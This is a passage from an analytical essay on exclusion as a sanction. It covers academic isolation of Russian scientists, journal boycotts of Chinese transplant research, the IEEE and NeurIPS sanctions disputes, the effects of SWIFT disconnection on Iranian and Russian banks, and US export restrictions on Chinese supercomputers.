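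Foreign exclusion may have hastened some of this. Orlova describes Russia's bans on Western universities as a response to the break in cooperation. By May 2026 the authorities had declared at least 18 universities and academic programmes "undesirable", including Stanford and Yale. Anyone in Russia who works for one risks up to five years in prison. But the people who signed the letter first came under pressure for opposing the war, and a government fighting a long war would probably have watched its scientists more closely anyway.

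The causes can overlap in a single case. In The Moscow Times' *Alienated From West, Russia's Scientists Grapple With Working in Isolation* (2024), an earth scientist laments that Russia and the rest of the world can no longer share data on permafrost. Western institutions had cut those ties, but the scientist asked for anonymity because of Russia's wartime laws.

### Policy and purpose

The war continued through all of this, and Russia's policy towards its own scientists became harsher. Orlova's chronology records no demand that Russia could have met to regain its grants or access to databases. Without such a demand, exclusion could hardly compel Russia to change course, and the measures make more sense as condemnation or denial. Several dozen Russian rectors had signed a letter supporting the war, which gave foreign universities a reason to condemn their institutions whether or not doing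 so changed Russian policy.

According to 24 Канал's *ГУР обнародовало досье на 17 российских ученых, работающих в ВПК противника* (2026), Ukraine's military intelligence service published files in September 2026 on 17 Russian scientists who, it said, develop weapons while benefiting from international cooperation. The service called for the complete isolation of Russian science. If the files are accurate, four years of exclusion had not cut these scientists off from that cooperation.

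Orlova prefers narrower sanctions on people and institutions that contribute directly to the war. She would keep ties with other Russian scientists and help specialists emigrate so that their skills do not serve the regime. Long security checks and visa restrictions make it hard for them to find work in the West, and some who left have returned to Russian laboratories.

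## Do bans by journals and conferences change behaviour?

Bans by journals and conferences have not clearly changed anyone's conduct, and in the best-documented case the journals hardly enforced the ban. Since 2011 some journals and medical societies have refused Chinese transplant research that may have used organs from executed prisoners. They were targeting a practice, so a surgeon who gave it up could in principle keep publishing. Two other bans, by the engineering association IEEE in 2019 and by NeurIPS in 2026, excluded people because of their employer. Both organisations backed down within two weeks, after Chinese researchers protested.

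### The transplant boycott

More than 90% of the organs transplanted in China before 2010 came from prisoners, according to *Human rights violations in organ procurement practice in China* (2017). Someone awaiting execution can hardly give free consent, and a hospital that gets its organs from executions has an interest in the executions continuing. Chinese officials denied the practice until late 2005. A foreign ministry spokeswoman dismissed one surgeon's testimony to the US Congress in 2001 as "sensational lies" (Robertson, Hinde and Lavee, *Analysis of official deceased organ donation data casts doubt on the credibility of China's organ transplant reform*, 2019).

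In October 2011, the American bioethicist Arthur Caplan and four co-authors called in *The Lancet* for journals and meetings to boycott Chinese transplant research unless someone could verify that the organs had not come from executed prisoners. Caplan, Rockman and Turka soon announced a similar rule at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, which would consider no manuscript on human organ transplants unless its authors could substantiate that the donors had consented without coercion. A surgeon could comply by using voluntary donors and documenting their consent.

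The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) went further. In a new version of the transplant ethics statement it first approved in 2007, ISHLT (2022) refused all transplant research involving organs or tissue from donors in China, on the grounds that China's government was the only one still systematically supporting the use of executed prisoners' organs. The refusal applied to surgeons in China whether or not their donors had volunteered, so for the individual surgeon, a ban for conduct had become much more like a ban for affiliation. The likely reason is that editors abroad cannot check consent forms from Chinese hospitals, so a rule that depends on those forms is easy to cheat.

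ISHLT stated what would end its ban, which CERN never did for Russia. It promised to review the policy every year "pending independently obtained proof that these practices have ceased". But only the Chinese government could let independent investigators in to obtain that proof. A surgeon who disliked the practices could do little except lobby officials or emigrate.

Sharif, Stone and Hughes note in *ISHLT, transplant ethics and forced organ harvesting* that the policy set ISHLT apart from other transplant societies, so its targets could still go to other meetings. Under a new framework from July 2026, which starts with abstracts for the 2027 annual meeting, ISHLT will decide whether it has enough confidence that a given submission meets its ethical principles, rather than certify countries or hospitals (ISHLT, 2026). That sounds closer to the rule of the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*,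 although it is unclear what evidence would give ISHLT enough confidence in a submission from China.

### How journals enforced it

In 2019 the bioethicist Wendy Rogers and colleagues published a literature review in *BMJ Open*. They searched three databases for papers published in English between January 2000 and April 2017 on people who had received hearts, livers or lungs in mainland China. They found 445 studies covering 85,477 transplants, and checked each study for three things.

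| What the paper reported | Papers that did so |
|---|---|
| Whether any organs came from executed prisoners | 33 (7%) |
| Consent of the donors | 6 (1%) |
| Approval by an ethics committee | 324 (73%) |

Editors evidently often required an ethics statement, since nearly three quarters of the papers had one, but they did not ask where the organs came from. Even the few papers that addressed the question are unreliable. Nineteen of those that denied using prisoners' organs included a total of 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when, by Rogers' account, China had no volunteer donor programme. Romano and Piazza (2012), in *The Use of Organs from Executed Prisoners in China*, mention a pilot programme from 2007, but it can't have supplied many organs. Robertson and colleagues report that Chinese officials admitted that only 130 of some 120,000 transplants between 1977 and 2009 were voluntary.

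The review measured only what authors disclosed, and a hospital with willing donors could have failed to mention them in its paper. It also pooled 17 years of publications, 11 of them from before the call for a boycott, so the totals do not show whether editors became stricter after 2011. They do show that a Chinese transplant surgeon could expect to publish abroad without saying whether donors had consented. In the simple model, the chance of detection was close to zero, so the ban could hardly deter anyone.

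Rogers and her colleagues called on journals to retract the papers pending investigation, and some did. In July 2019 *PLOS ONE* retracted a study of cancers after liver transplants. *Retraction: De novo Cancers Following Liver Transplantation* (2019) reports that the study's authors insisted all the organs had been donated voluntarily but provided no consent forms or proof of ethics approval. *RETRACTION: Identification of Recurrence‐Related MicroRNAs* concerns a paper on liver transplants from 2002 to 2007. The paper reported approval by the review boards of two hospitals, but the publisher still had serious doubts about the organs because the operations predated any voluntary donation programme. The paper's authors never answered the publisher's questions. By the time a journal retracts a paper on operations from 2007, the surgeons have probably already had most of the career benefit from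 it.

### Did China stop?

Chinese officials made their main promises soon after the boycott call. In March 2012, five months after the *Lancet* article, the deputy health minister, Huang Jiefu, announced that China would stop transplanting executed prisoners' organs within three to five years. In November 2013, the heads of 38 large transplant centres signed a commitment to stop. In December 2014, China declared that from January 2015 it would use only organs donated voluntarily by citizens.

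The timing suggests that foreign pressure helped, but reform had begun earlier. Chinese officials first admitted using organs from executed prisoners in 2005, six years before the call for a boycott. China's highest court took back the final review of death sentences in 2007, and executions are thought to have fallen sharply afterwards, so hospitals would have needed another source of organs even if no foreign journal had objected.

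Whether the practice ended is also disputed. Allison, Caplan and colleagues (2015), in *Historical development and current status of organ procurement from death-row prisoners*, acknowledge that many doctors around the world believe it did, but doubt it themselves. *Human rights violations in organ procurement practice in China* notes that the law did not change after the 2014 announcement, so hospitals can still legally use a prisoner's organs if the prisoner consents. Robertson and colleagues examined the official counts of voluntary donors and found that the yearly totals followed a simple mathematical curve almost exactly. Because real donations are never that regular, they suspect that someone made the numbers up. If so, officials may have responded to the boycott with concealment, by producing the statistics foreigners wanted.

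Neither side can settle the matter without inspectors in the hospitals. The 2017 paper proposes making international acceptance of Chinese transplants conditional on a law against using executed prisoners' organs. Unlike ISHLT's condition, such a law would be easy for outsiders to verify, but its passage would not prove that hospitals obeyed it.

### IEEE and Huawei

In May 2019 the US government put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List. IEEE, which is based in New York and publishes many leading engineering journals, then told its editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors. A manuscript under review is not yet public, so showing it to someone at Huawei might have counted as exporting technology without a licence. Huawei's researchers could still submit papers.

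Chinese academics protested, and the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, suspended its cooperation with IEEE's Communications Society. On 2 June IEEE dropped the limit, explaining that the Commerce Department had clarified how the export rules applied to its publishing. IEEE had never accused the reviewers of anything, and no Huawei engineer could have remained a reviewer by behaving differently.

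### NeurIPS in March 2026

NeurIPS released the handbook for its 2026 conference on Monday 23 March. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the foundation behind the conference said it could not provide services such as peer review and publication to representatives of sanctioned organisations. The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers many sanctions, including those on Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Reuters noted that Huawei had sponsored the conference before.

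On Wednesday 25 March the CCF asked Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do any academic work for it. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, it also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences if the organisers did not correct the rule promptly. The threat is serious because Chinese universities use the catalogue when they decide on promotions. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reports that the Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal.

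The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national federation of scientific societies, joined in on Thursday, accusing the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange (Tang 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Two researchers at the Chinese company Tencent turned down senior roles at the conference. *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that some people whom the rule did not affect also refused to help, including Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, who announced that she would not referee any papers.

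In its *Statement* (2026) of Friday 27 March, CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to conferences in China, or to international ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. Papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 would also no longer count as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects. However, CAST would still recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese scientific society had evaluated it. Baptista reports that NeurIPS apologised and narrowed the rule soon afterwards.

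### What the lists forbid

The Treasury's sanctions office keeps several lists with different legal effects. The strictest covers Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), a category the United States often uses against terrorists and drug traffickers. Americans must freeze an SDN's property and may do almost no business with it, including providing services. The NeurIPS foundation's *Institutional Eligibility* counts peer review, editing and publishing as services, so the foundation rejects submissions from SDNs and from anyone it reasonably believes to be affiliated with one.

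A separate Treasury list restricts only investment in the securities of companies that the US government links to China's military or surveillance industries. Huawei, SMIC and the AI company SenseTime are on it, so Americans may review SenseTime's papers even though they may not buy its shares. The search tool returns names from both lists, so treating every result as a ban would have excluded companies that the law allowed NeurIPS to serve. The lists are easy to confuse. Tang reports that the original ban followed the SDN list, and the corrected NeurIPS page attributes that list to the State Department, although Treasury maintains it.

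NeurIPS may still be stricter than it needs to be. The Transmitter reports that in 2004 the Treasury's sanctions office reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, and IEEE went on reviewing and editing work from Iran and Cuba. That decision covered whole countries, so it does not settle what a conference may do for a listed organisation. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor in London, thinks the organisers should at least disclose whether they have asked for an exemption.

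The CCF did not get the equal rights it had demanded for all institutions. NeurIPS returned to its earlier practice, which still excludes every organisation on the SDN list. Because NeurIPS dropped only the part of the ban that no law required, the reversal is weak evidence of what a boycott could achieve against an organiser with no legal choice.

### After the apology

The Wire China reported in April that CAST still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers, and that Chinese researchers were arguing over whether to submit before the May deadline. A former area chair, one of the senior people who oversee reviewing, said many of his peers had decided not to submit for fear of looking "politically incorrect" at home. He also said that CAST and other national bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising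 committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model predicts this response, and a mistake that lasted only four days was enough to prompt it. It is too early to tell whether the Chinese conferences will gain much from it. Chinese and American researchers were already collaborating less, and Marina Zhang, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that their joint work on AI peaked in 2019.

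There is no sign that CAST has restored recognition, but its statement covers only the 2026 conference, so the penalty will lapse unless CAST renews it. The CCF seems not to have carried out its threat. The listing site myhuiban still shows NeurIPS in the CCF's top class, though such sites can be out of date.

NeurIPS 2026, which opened in Sydney on 6 December with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris, was the largest yet. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 papers in the main track and about 35,000 attendees. KrASIA reports 5,290 accepted papers and roughly 25,000 attendees for 2025. Chinese institutions were the largest source of papers that year, so the number of papers would probably not have grown by almost half if they had withdrawn en masse. But the totals do not give China's share, so there may have been a smaller withdrawal.

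Scientists from mainland China took part. NeurIPS lists people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group on its organising committee. Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, was on the programme as an invited speaker in Sydney. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes him as the first person working at a mainland Chinese university or institute to give an invited talk at the main venue.

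In 2026, the CCF moved IJCAI, a general AI conference, from the top class of its rankings to the second. Researchers in China still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total, and NetEase's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026) infers that the rankings matter less than people think. Some of those researchers may have submitted before they heard about the change, which would weaken the inference. CAST's measures also went further than a lower ranking by removing travel money.

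### What an author loses

An AI researcher whom NeurIPS turns away can post the same paper online the same day, and colleagues will read it. The researcher loses the prestige of passing a selective review, the reviewers' criticism, and a chance to meet employers who recruit at the conference. Other venues offer much of the same. Xin reports that mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contributions from the top 50 institutions at ICLR, another leading AI conference, in April 2026.

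Researchers can lose some access to conferences and journals without being banned. Chinese scientists accounted for 26% of registrations at IJCAI in Germany, but far fewer seem to have come, partly because a German consulate refused many of them visas. After 2022, Russian institutes could still publish in journals but not subscribe to them.

Refusing a transplant surgeon's research can hurt the surgeon's academic reputation and perhaps embarrass the ministry, but that loss is small compared with what the forbidden organ procurement brings in. The hospital still needs organs to treat its patients, and it can operate without a foreign journal's approval.

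A ban that works as intended also deprives outsiders of evidence. Rogers and her colleagues could challenge 2,688 transplants only because the surgeons had published the dates and numbers of their operations. If journals had rejected all 445 papers, that evidence would have been much harder to find. Editors could reduce this loss by recording what they reject, or by asking about the organs and publishing the answers. A journal that prints everything, however, rewards the surgeons and lets others build on research that may have depended on executions.

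### Why Chinese computer scientists could hit back

A conference depends on its contributors for papers and unpaid reviewing, so excluding a large group damages the conference as well as the group. Anthony Zador, an American neuroscientist, called the original NeurIPS rule "pointless and self-destructive". Chinese authors have become hard to replace. The Association for Computing Machinery, one of the main publishers in the field, told The Wire China that corresponding authors based in China accounted for 40% of its 40,000 articles in the past year (about 16,000), double their share in 2020.

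The size of the scientific community alone would not have been enough for an effective boycott. An author who stays away alone gives up a publication and changes nothing, so most people would rather leave the boycotting to others. CAST and the CCF could change those incentives. Once NeurIPS papers no longer counted towards CAST's grants, authors had less to lose by submitting elsewhere, and those who ignored the appeal risked disapproval at home. Few other scientific communities of that size have national bodies with so much influence over careers.

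Iranian researchers have never had comparable leverage. Roudi has never been to NeurIPS, partly because visas for conferences in the United States are so hard to get, and conference organisers do not notice when a few people like him are absent. There are more Chinese transplant surgeons, but organising a protest would have been awkward for them because their government had promised to end the practice that the journals objected to, and a public campaign would have drawn attention to whether it had done so.

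## What happened to banks cut off from SWIFT?

Banks cut off from SWIFT can usually still make some payments abroad, but the routes are longer and cost more. Excluding Iranian banks in 2012 may have helped bring about a nuclear agreement, but excluding Russian banks since 2022 has not stopped the war in Ukraine. SWIFT can lose most of a country's banks and still work almost as well for everyone else, whereas Chinese computer scientists could hurt NeurIPS by leaving it.

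### Messages and accounts

SWIFT, founded in 1973 and based in Belgium, connects more than 11,000 financial institutions. It carries their payment instructions but holds no money. Banks move the money through correspondent banking, in which one bank keeps an account for another and makes payments on its behalf.

The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre in Chicago, gives the example of a Belarusian fertiliser producer that sells to a customer in Azerbaijan for dollars. The Azerbaijani bank has a dollar account at JPMorgan, and the Belarusian bank has one at Citibank. JPMorgan debits the Azerbaijani bank's account and pays Citibank through the US central bank, where both US banks hold accounts. Citibank then credits the Belarusian bank, which pays the producer.

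If the Belarusian bank lost only its SWIFT connection, it could still use its account at Citibank by sending instructions by telex, fax or email, though more slowly. If Citibank closed the account, the bank couldn't use SWIFT to make dollar payments until it found another correspondent. Governments usually target SWIFT access and correspondent accounts at the same time. The EU has also frozen the assets of most of the Russian banks it removed from SWIFT, or banned transactions with them, so it is hard to tell how much harm the loss of SWIFT does by itself.

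### Iran's disconnections and the threat to Russia

In early 2012 a US Senate committee approved a bill that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself if it kept serving Iranian banks. The EU then banned messaging services for the Iranian institutions it had sanctioned, and in March SWIFT disconnected about two dozen of them. *How Disastrous Would Disconnection From SWIFT Be for Russia?* (Shagina, 2021) reports that Iran lost almost half its oil export revenue and 30% of its foreign trade. Much of that loss probably had other causes, because the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil that year.

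Many Iranian banks regained access in 2016 under the nuclear agreement. When the United States left the agreement in 2018, it threatened SWIFT's board with sanctions. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again, although the EU still supported the agreement. European governments set up a separate payment channel for humanitarian trade with Iran, but it never became a useful replacement.

In August 2014, Britain urged European leaders to consider cutting off Russia from SWIFT because it had annexed Crimea that spring. They dropped the idea, but Russia's central bank built its own messaging network, the System for Transfer of Financial Messages (SPFS). The bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, told parliament in 2022 that the bank had developed SPFS when the threat first appeared, according to TASS's *Some 52 entities from 12 states have joined Russian analogue of SWIFT*. Her statement is unusually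 direct evidence that a threat of exclusion can prompt its target to develop an alternative, as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model predicts.

The threat returned in April 2021, when the European Parliament called for Russia's exclusion from SWIFT if its troops invaded Ukraine. A Kremlin spokesman called the threat serious. Russia therefore had much clearer notice of this penalty before the 2022 invasion than it had of losing CERN. But the Parliament could not impose the penalty, and Shagina thought it unlikely because American and German banks, which used SWIFT the most to send messages to Russian banks, would lose the most. In terms of the simple model of deterrence, Russia had reason to think the chance of punishment was low.

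The EU removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT in March 2022 and three more in June, including Sberbank, the largest. It initially spared Gazprombank, which handled energy payments. By September 2025, 93 Russian institutions had lost their connection, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Russia without SWIFT* (2025). Reuters reports that in July 2026 the EU added a transaction ban on 33 banks, which includes disconnecting them from SWIFT.

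### What sanctioned banks lost

*Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) measures how sanctions affect a bank's access to payments. It combines data on correspondent accounts in each currency with the sanctions lists of the United States, the EU and Britain from 2021 to 2025. Most of the newly sanctioned banks were Russian.

An earlier abstract of *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* describes a comparison between sanctioned and unsanctioned banks in the same country. Such a comparison is needed because banks were closing correspondent accounts anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and "De-Risking" Issues* cites a fall of about 20% in correspondent banking relationships worldwide between 2012 and 2019.

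The table below, from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, gives the share of sanctioned banks with at least one correspondent in each currency. It covers only banks that reported a correspondent in at least one currency.

| Currency | Before sanctions | After sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 87% | 28% |
| Euro | 85% | 22% |
| Pound | 53% | 9% |

American, European and Asian banks stopped handling dollars for banks that the United States had sanctioned. Sanctioned banks also lost correspondent banks in Chinese yuan and, to a lesser degree, in roubles.

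The access that remained was worse. Matvos and Neiman measure how central a bank is in a network using PageRank, which is roughly the chance of finding yourself at that bank if you move at random along the links between banks. The values for the whole network add up to 100%. The combined value of a typical target's dollar correspondents fell from about 12% before sanctions to about 3% afterwards, mainly because large American banks had closed the target's accounts. Ten banks hold 77% of the dollar network's total, so being refused by a few of them can greatly reduce a bank's access.

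For sanctioned banks that could still pay in dollars, the chain of banks needed to reach their main trading partners typically grew by about a third. Each extra bank makes its own checks and could fail before passing the money on.

The study covers sanctions on banks in general and does not isolate the effect of removal from SWIFT. Its percentages could also understate or overstate the damage. They understate it when a bank that lost every correspondent drops out of the table, and overstate it when a bank hides its remaining correspondents.

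*The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2024) avoids relying on self-reporting by using payment data from the euro area's main settlement system. It finds that the EU sanctions of 2014 and 2022 greatly reduced transactions with the accounts of sanctioned Russian banks. Some of these accounts fell out of use, and others handled less.

### Banks and firms that nobody had sanctioned

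Matvos and Neiman found that in Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia, where sanctions had expanded most, unsanctioned banks also lost connections in dollars, euros and pounds. Customers of sanctioned banks therefore had less to gain from moving to other banks in the same country, which might otherwise have kept the country's overall losses small. Comparing sanctioned banks with unsanctioned ones understates the total damage because both groups suffered.

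Matvos and Neiman think the likely reason is over-compliance, which bankers call "de-risking". A foreign bank may drop a lawful client because it fears future sanctions or finds the checks too expensive. In 2014 the United States fined the French bank BNP Paribas almost $9 billion for handling payments for sanctioned countries, and the risk of such a fine outweighs what a bank could earn from any one client in Minsk. SWIFT also went beyond its orders in 2017. Belgium told it to block the North Korean banks under UN sanctions, and it disconnected the country's other banks as well.

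The unsanctioned banks turned to the yuan more than their growing trade with China can explain. In 2021, the dollar or the euro offered the shortest route from Belarusian banks to more than 80% of financial institutions abroad, and the yuan almost never did. By 2025, the combined share of the dollar and the euro had fallen to less than half, while the yuan's had risen to about 20%, more than the dollar's alone. In emerging and developing economies without heavy sanctions, the yuan's share of shortest routes rose by only about one percentage point, so the fragmentation that theorists fear had barely reached their payment routes.

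Over-compliance also followed the much milder sanctions of 2014, which restricted new credit for a small group of large Russian firms. Banks could lawfully lend to almost any other Russian firm, in any currency. But between 2014 and 2021, the dollar's share of foreign banks' claims on Russia fell from 65% to 25%, while the euro's rose from 20% to 45% (Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry, 2025, *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit*). Unsanctioned firms accounted for the entire increase in euro debt, so borrowers were not using euros to get around the rules.

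Garofalo and his colleagues used confidential data on all the foreign claims of banks in Britain. Banks with parent companies in sanctioning countries cut their claims on Russia by about half compared with other banks. Part of that drop was compliance with the sanctions, since the figure includes loans to sanctioned firms. But banks from countries that had imposed no sanctions also moved out of the dollar.

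Unsanctioned Russian firms paid about half a percentage point more interest on dollar loans than on comparable euro loans, a rough price for the risk of late repayment. Dollar payments normally pass through a correspondent bank in the United States, which US authorities can punish for a forbidden payment even if it did not know who was behind it. The bank may therefore refuse any doubtful payment, leaving the lender unpaid when the loan is due.

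Garofalo and colleagues also found some sign of a wider effect. Banks that had been lending to Russia switched from dollars to euros for some of their loans to other countries, mainly those less aligned with the West. Matvos and Neiman's figures show nothing similar for payment routes, perhaps because a bank can write its next loan in another currency more easily than it can rebuild its correspondent network.

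### The Russian and Chinese alternatives

Like SWIFT, SPFS carries messages, so it works efficiently only between banks that already have correspondent relations, according to the Bank of Russia. Those relations are easy to arrange inside Russia. SPFS carried about 20% of domestic transfers in 2021, according to Shagina. TASS's *Financial messaging system comprising 556 participants* reports that it was the main channel for domestic payment messages by the end of 2023.

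SPFS has grown more slowly abroad. It had 52 foreign participants in April 2022 and 159 at the end of 2023. Only 18 joined in 2024, bringing the total to 177 from 24 countries, according to Interfax's *18 non-residents from 4 countries join Financial Messaging System in 2024* (2025). Most member banks are in the former Soviet Union, with some in countries such as Iran and China, according to the Riksbank's *Polarisation and fragmentation in the global payments infrastructure* (2025). Joining can itself lead to exclusion, as with a Kyrgyz bank whose connection to SPFS led the EU to ban transactions with it, according to the EU diplomatic service's *21st package of sanctions*.

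In *Can countries replace SWIFT?*, the economists Mesbah Sharaf and Abdelhalem Shahen test how well Russia coped without SWIFT. They used monthly data from March 2020 to February 2024 on Russia's goods exports and its international reserves, the foreign assets a central bank holds to support the currency. Exports stayed high after the exclusion, but much of this strength disappeared once they accounted for the surge in oil prices. Reserves fell sharply and remained under pressure. Writing in Asia Times, they conclude that SPFS, Russia's own financial messaging system, "worked as a buffer, not as an equivalent".

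The conclusion is plausible, but these two measures alone cannot establish it. Western governments sanctioned Russia's central bank within days of announcing the SWIFT removals, so reserves could have fallen for reasons that no messaging system could fix. Judging how much SPFS cushioned the shock would also require knowing what would have happened without it, which neither measure shows. The membership figures are better evidence that SPFS falls short of SWIFT, since a Russian exporter can use it only with a foreign buyer whose bank has joined.

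Ukraine's foreign intelligence service reports that Russian SWIFT traffic fell by 55.5% in 2022, to 70 million messages, which implies about 157 million in 2021. By 2024 it was down to 18 million. That is still a good deal of contact with the outside world, not the "complete isolation" that Komersant Ukrainian says these figures prove. Russia also lost less than the fall suggests, because much of the missing traffic was domestic messages, which Russian banks now send through SPFS.

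China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), launched in 2015, does more than SPFS because it also clears and settles payments in yuan. In February 2023 it had 79 direct participants, which hold accounts in the system, and 1,287 indirect ones, which reach it through a direct participant. It processed about 15,000 transactions a day that year, compared with 250,000 at CHIPS, the main private American system for large dollar payments.

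CIPS still relies on SWIFT for most of its cross-border messages, mainly because banks outside China already use SWIFT to message one another. It could work without SWIFT, and some Russian banks are indirect participants. But a sanctioned Russian bank needs a direct participant willing to act for it. Matvos and Neiman found that sanctioned banks lost yuan correspondents, which suggests that many banks are unwilling. The yuan has therefore probably helped Russia's unsanctioned banks more than its sanctioned ones.

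Russian companies now do much of their foreign business in roubles. The rouble's share of payments for exports passed 52% in May 2025, while the share of the yuan and other "friendly" currencies fell to 33% from almost 50% a year earlier, according to Re: Russia (2025), an analysis site. Its analysts conclude that businesses find ways to trade but that foreign credit and investment have become impossible.

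### Whether exclusion changed conduct

Iran's case is more consistent than Russia's with the idea that sanctions can compel a government to change its policy. Iranian voters elected Hassan Rouhani in June 2013 after he promised to seek relief from sanctions. An interim nuclear deal followed that November and the full agreement in July 2015. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) finds that sanctions were most intense in 2011 and 2012, just before the talks made progress.

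It is unknown how much of this was due to the SWIFT cutoff, since Iran was also losing its oil customers and its access to foreign banks. But the cutoff was at least part of a bargain whose terms both sides could describe. Iran would get its banks reconnected in return for accepting the nuclear limits, without having to change its government or give up enrichment altogether.

The second disconnection damaged that bargain, because Iran's banks lost access to SWIFT while the country was still complying. Iran has signed no comparable agreement since. Sanctions after 2018 were below their earlier peak on the newspaper measure, so weaker pressure may partly explain why. But Iranian leaders also had much less reason to believe that another agreement would keep their banks connected.

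Russia kept fighting despite sanctions. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) finds that sanctions have constrained Russia's resources for war but are not enough by themselves, and that Ukraine still needs money and weapons from its partners. As late as November 2026, the EU was preparing a 22nd sanctions package while Russian attacks continued, according to *More Russia Sanctions Coming* (Kenyon, 2026).

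Access to SWIFT still had some bargaining value. In March 2025, Moscow asked for Rosselkhozbank, its state agricultural bank, to be reconnected as a condition of a limited truce in the Black Sea. The EU answered that Russia would first have to withdraw from Ukraine, and in July 2026 it froze the bank's assets. A government may well want its banks reconnected, but not enough to give up a war. Iran's leaders faced a smaller demand, and their banks had no equivalent of Russia's SPFS messaging system to fall back on when SWIFT first cut them off.

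### Whether payments became harder to trace

Some payments have become harder for outsiders to trace. The United States has access to some SWIFT data, and Russia designed SPFS partly to hide its payments from the US government. Interfax (2025) reports that Russia's central bank hid the list of SPFS participants in April 2022, after new sanctions. This protects foreign members from punishment and leaves outsiders with little more than the totals the bank chooses to announce.

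Other payments bypass the banks' messaging networks. Russian businesses use cryptocurrencies, cash and netting, in which companies offset what they owe one another so that less money has to cross the border. The Russian state has gradually brought these improvised channels under its control, according to Re: Russia. Russian authorities may therefore see them fairly well even where Western investigators cannot.

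Longer correspondent chains also hide payments, because a bank in the middle knows the banks on either side of it but may know little about the customer at the far end. Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks* reports that American banks must monitor their correspondent accounts, but that complex international chains make suspicious payments hard to identify. Iranian money was still passing through American banks in September 2026, eight years after Iran's second disconnection. Some American officials worry that cracking down harder on dollar payments would disrupt lawful ones and weaken the system that gives the United States its influence.

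The United States and its allies had lost potential control over some lending to Russia even before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Garofalo and colleagues count a loan as controllable if it came from one of these countries' banks or was in dollars. They estimate that the share of such loans fell from nearly 100% before the 2014 sanctions to about 74% at the end of 2021. The estimate doesn't measure how much of this lending governments actually monitored.

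Investigators still find a good deal of money moving through banks despite sanctions. In July 2026 the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) said that sanctions had effectively cut Russia off from the global financial system. Two months later the *Financial Times* reported, according to the Ukrainian newspaper Капитал, that Russia had moved $7 billion through leading Western and Asian banks. This is small compared with Russia's foreign trade of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but it includes only the payments that someone traced.

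## Did US restrictions make China hide its supercomputers?

US export restrictions are probably the main reason China stopped reporting the speed of its largest supercomputers, but Chinese centres kept publishing results for at least two years after the United States restricted them in 2015. In June 2026, one of those centres returned with the fastest machine on the TOP500, the main world ranking. The restrictions applied to American processors and other goods, and nobody had ever barred China from the ranking.

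### The list

The TOP500 list of supercomputers began in 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Germany, and its organisers now publish it every June and November, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). To enter, an operator runs High Performance Linpack, a standard test of how fast a machine solves a very large set of simultaneous equations, and submits the score. An entry also describes the site, the processors and often the power consumption, so the list is a public record of what each country can build and whose chips it uses. The Associated Press's *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026) notes that people sometimes treat the list as a measure of a country's technological strength.

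The list has gaps because entry is voluntary, and most large American cloud companies do not enter. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) cites research suggesting that a machine belonging to the AI company xAI was already more powerful in 2025 than El Capitan, the US government's fastest. China, by contrast, used to enter eagerly. It first reached the top in 2010, and by 2017 it had 202 machines on the list to America's 143, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*.

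### What the United States restricted

In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship processors for certain Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel applied and the department refused, as the company confirmed to The Register (2015). On 18 February 2015 the department added four Chinese institutions to the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the reason was that NUDT had used American processors to build two supercomputers that the US government believed served work on nuclear explosives. One of the two, Tianhe-2, led the TOP500 ranking from 2013 to 2015, and the Entity List decision did not remove it from the ranking.

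China first responded by openly replacing American chips with its own. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, at the national centre in Wuxi, ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer at 93 petaflops, or 93 quadrillion calculations a second. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology designed the machine's main chips, according to CGTN's *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019). The work must have started before the 2015 listing, because the sixteen months between the listing and the ranking were too short to design a processor and build a machine of that size.

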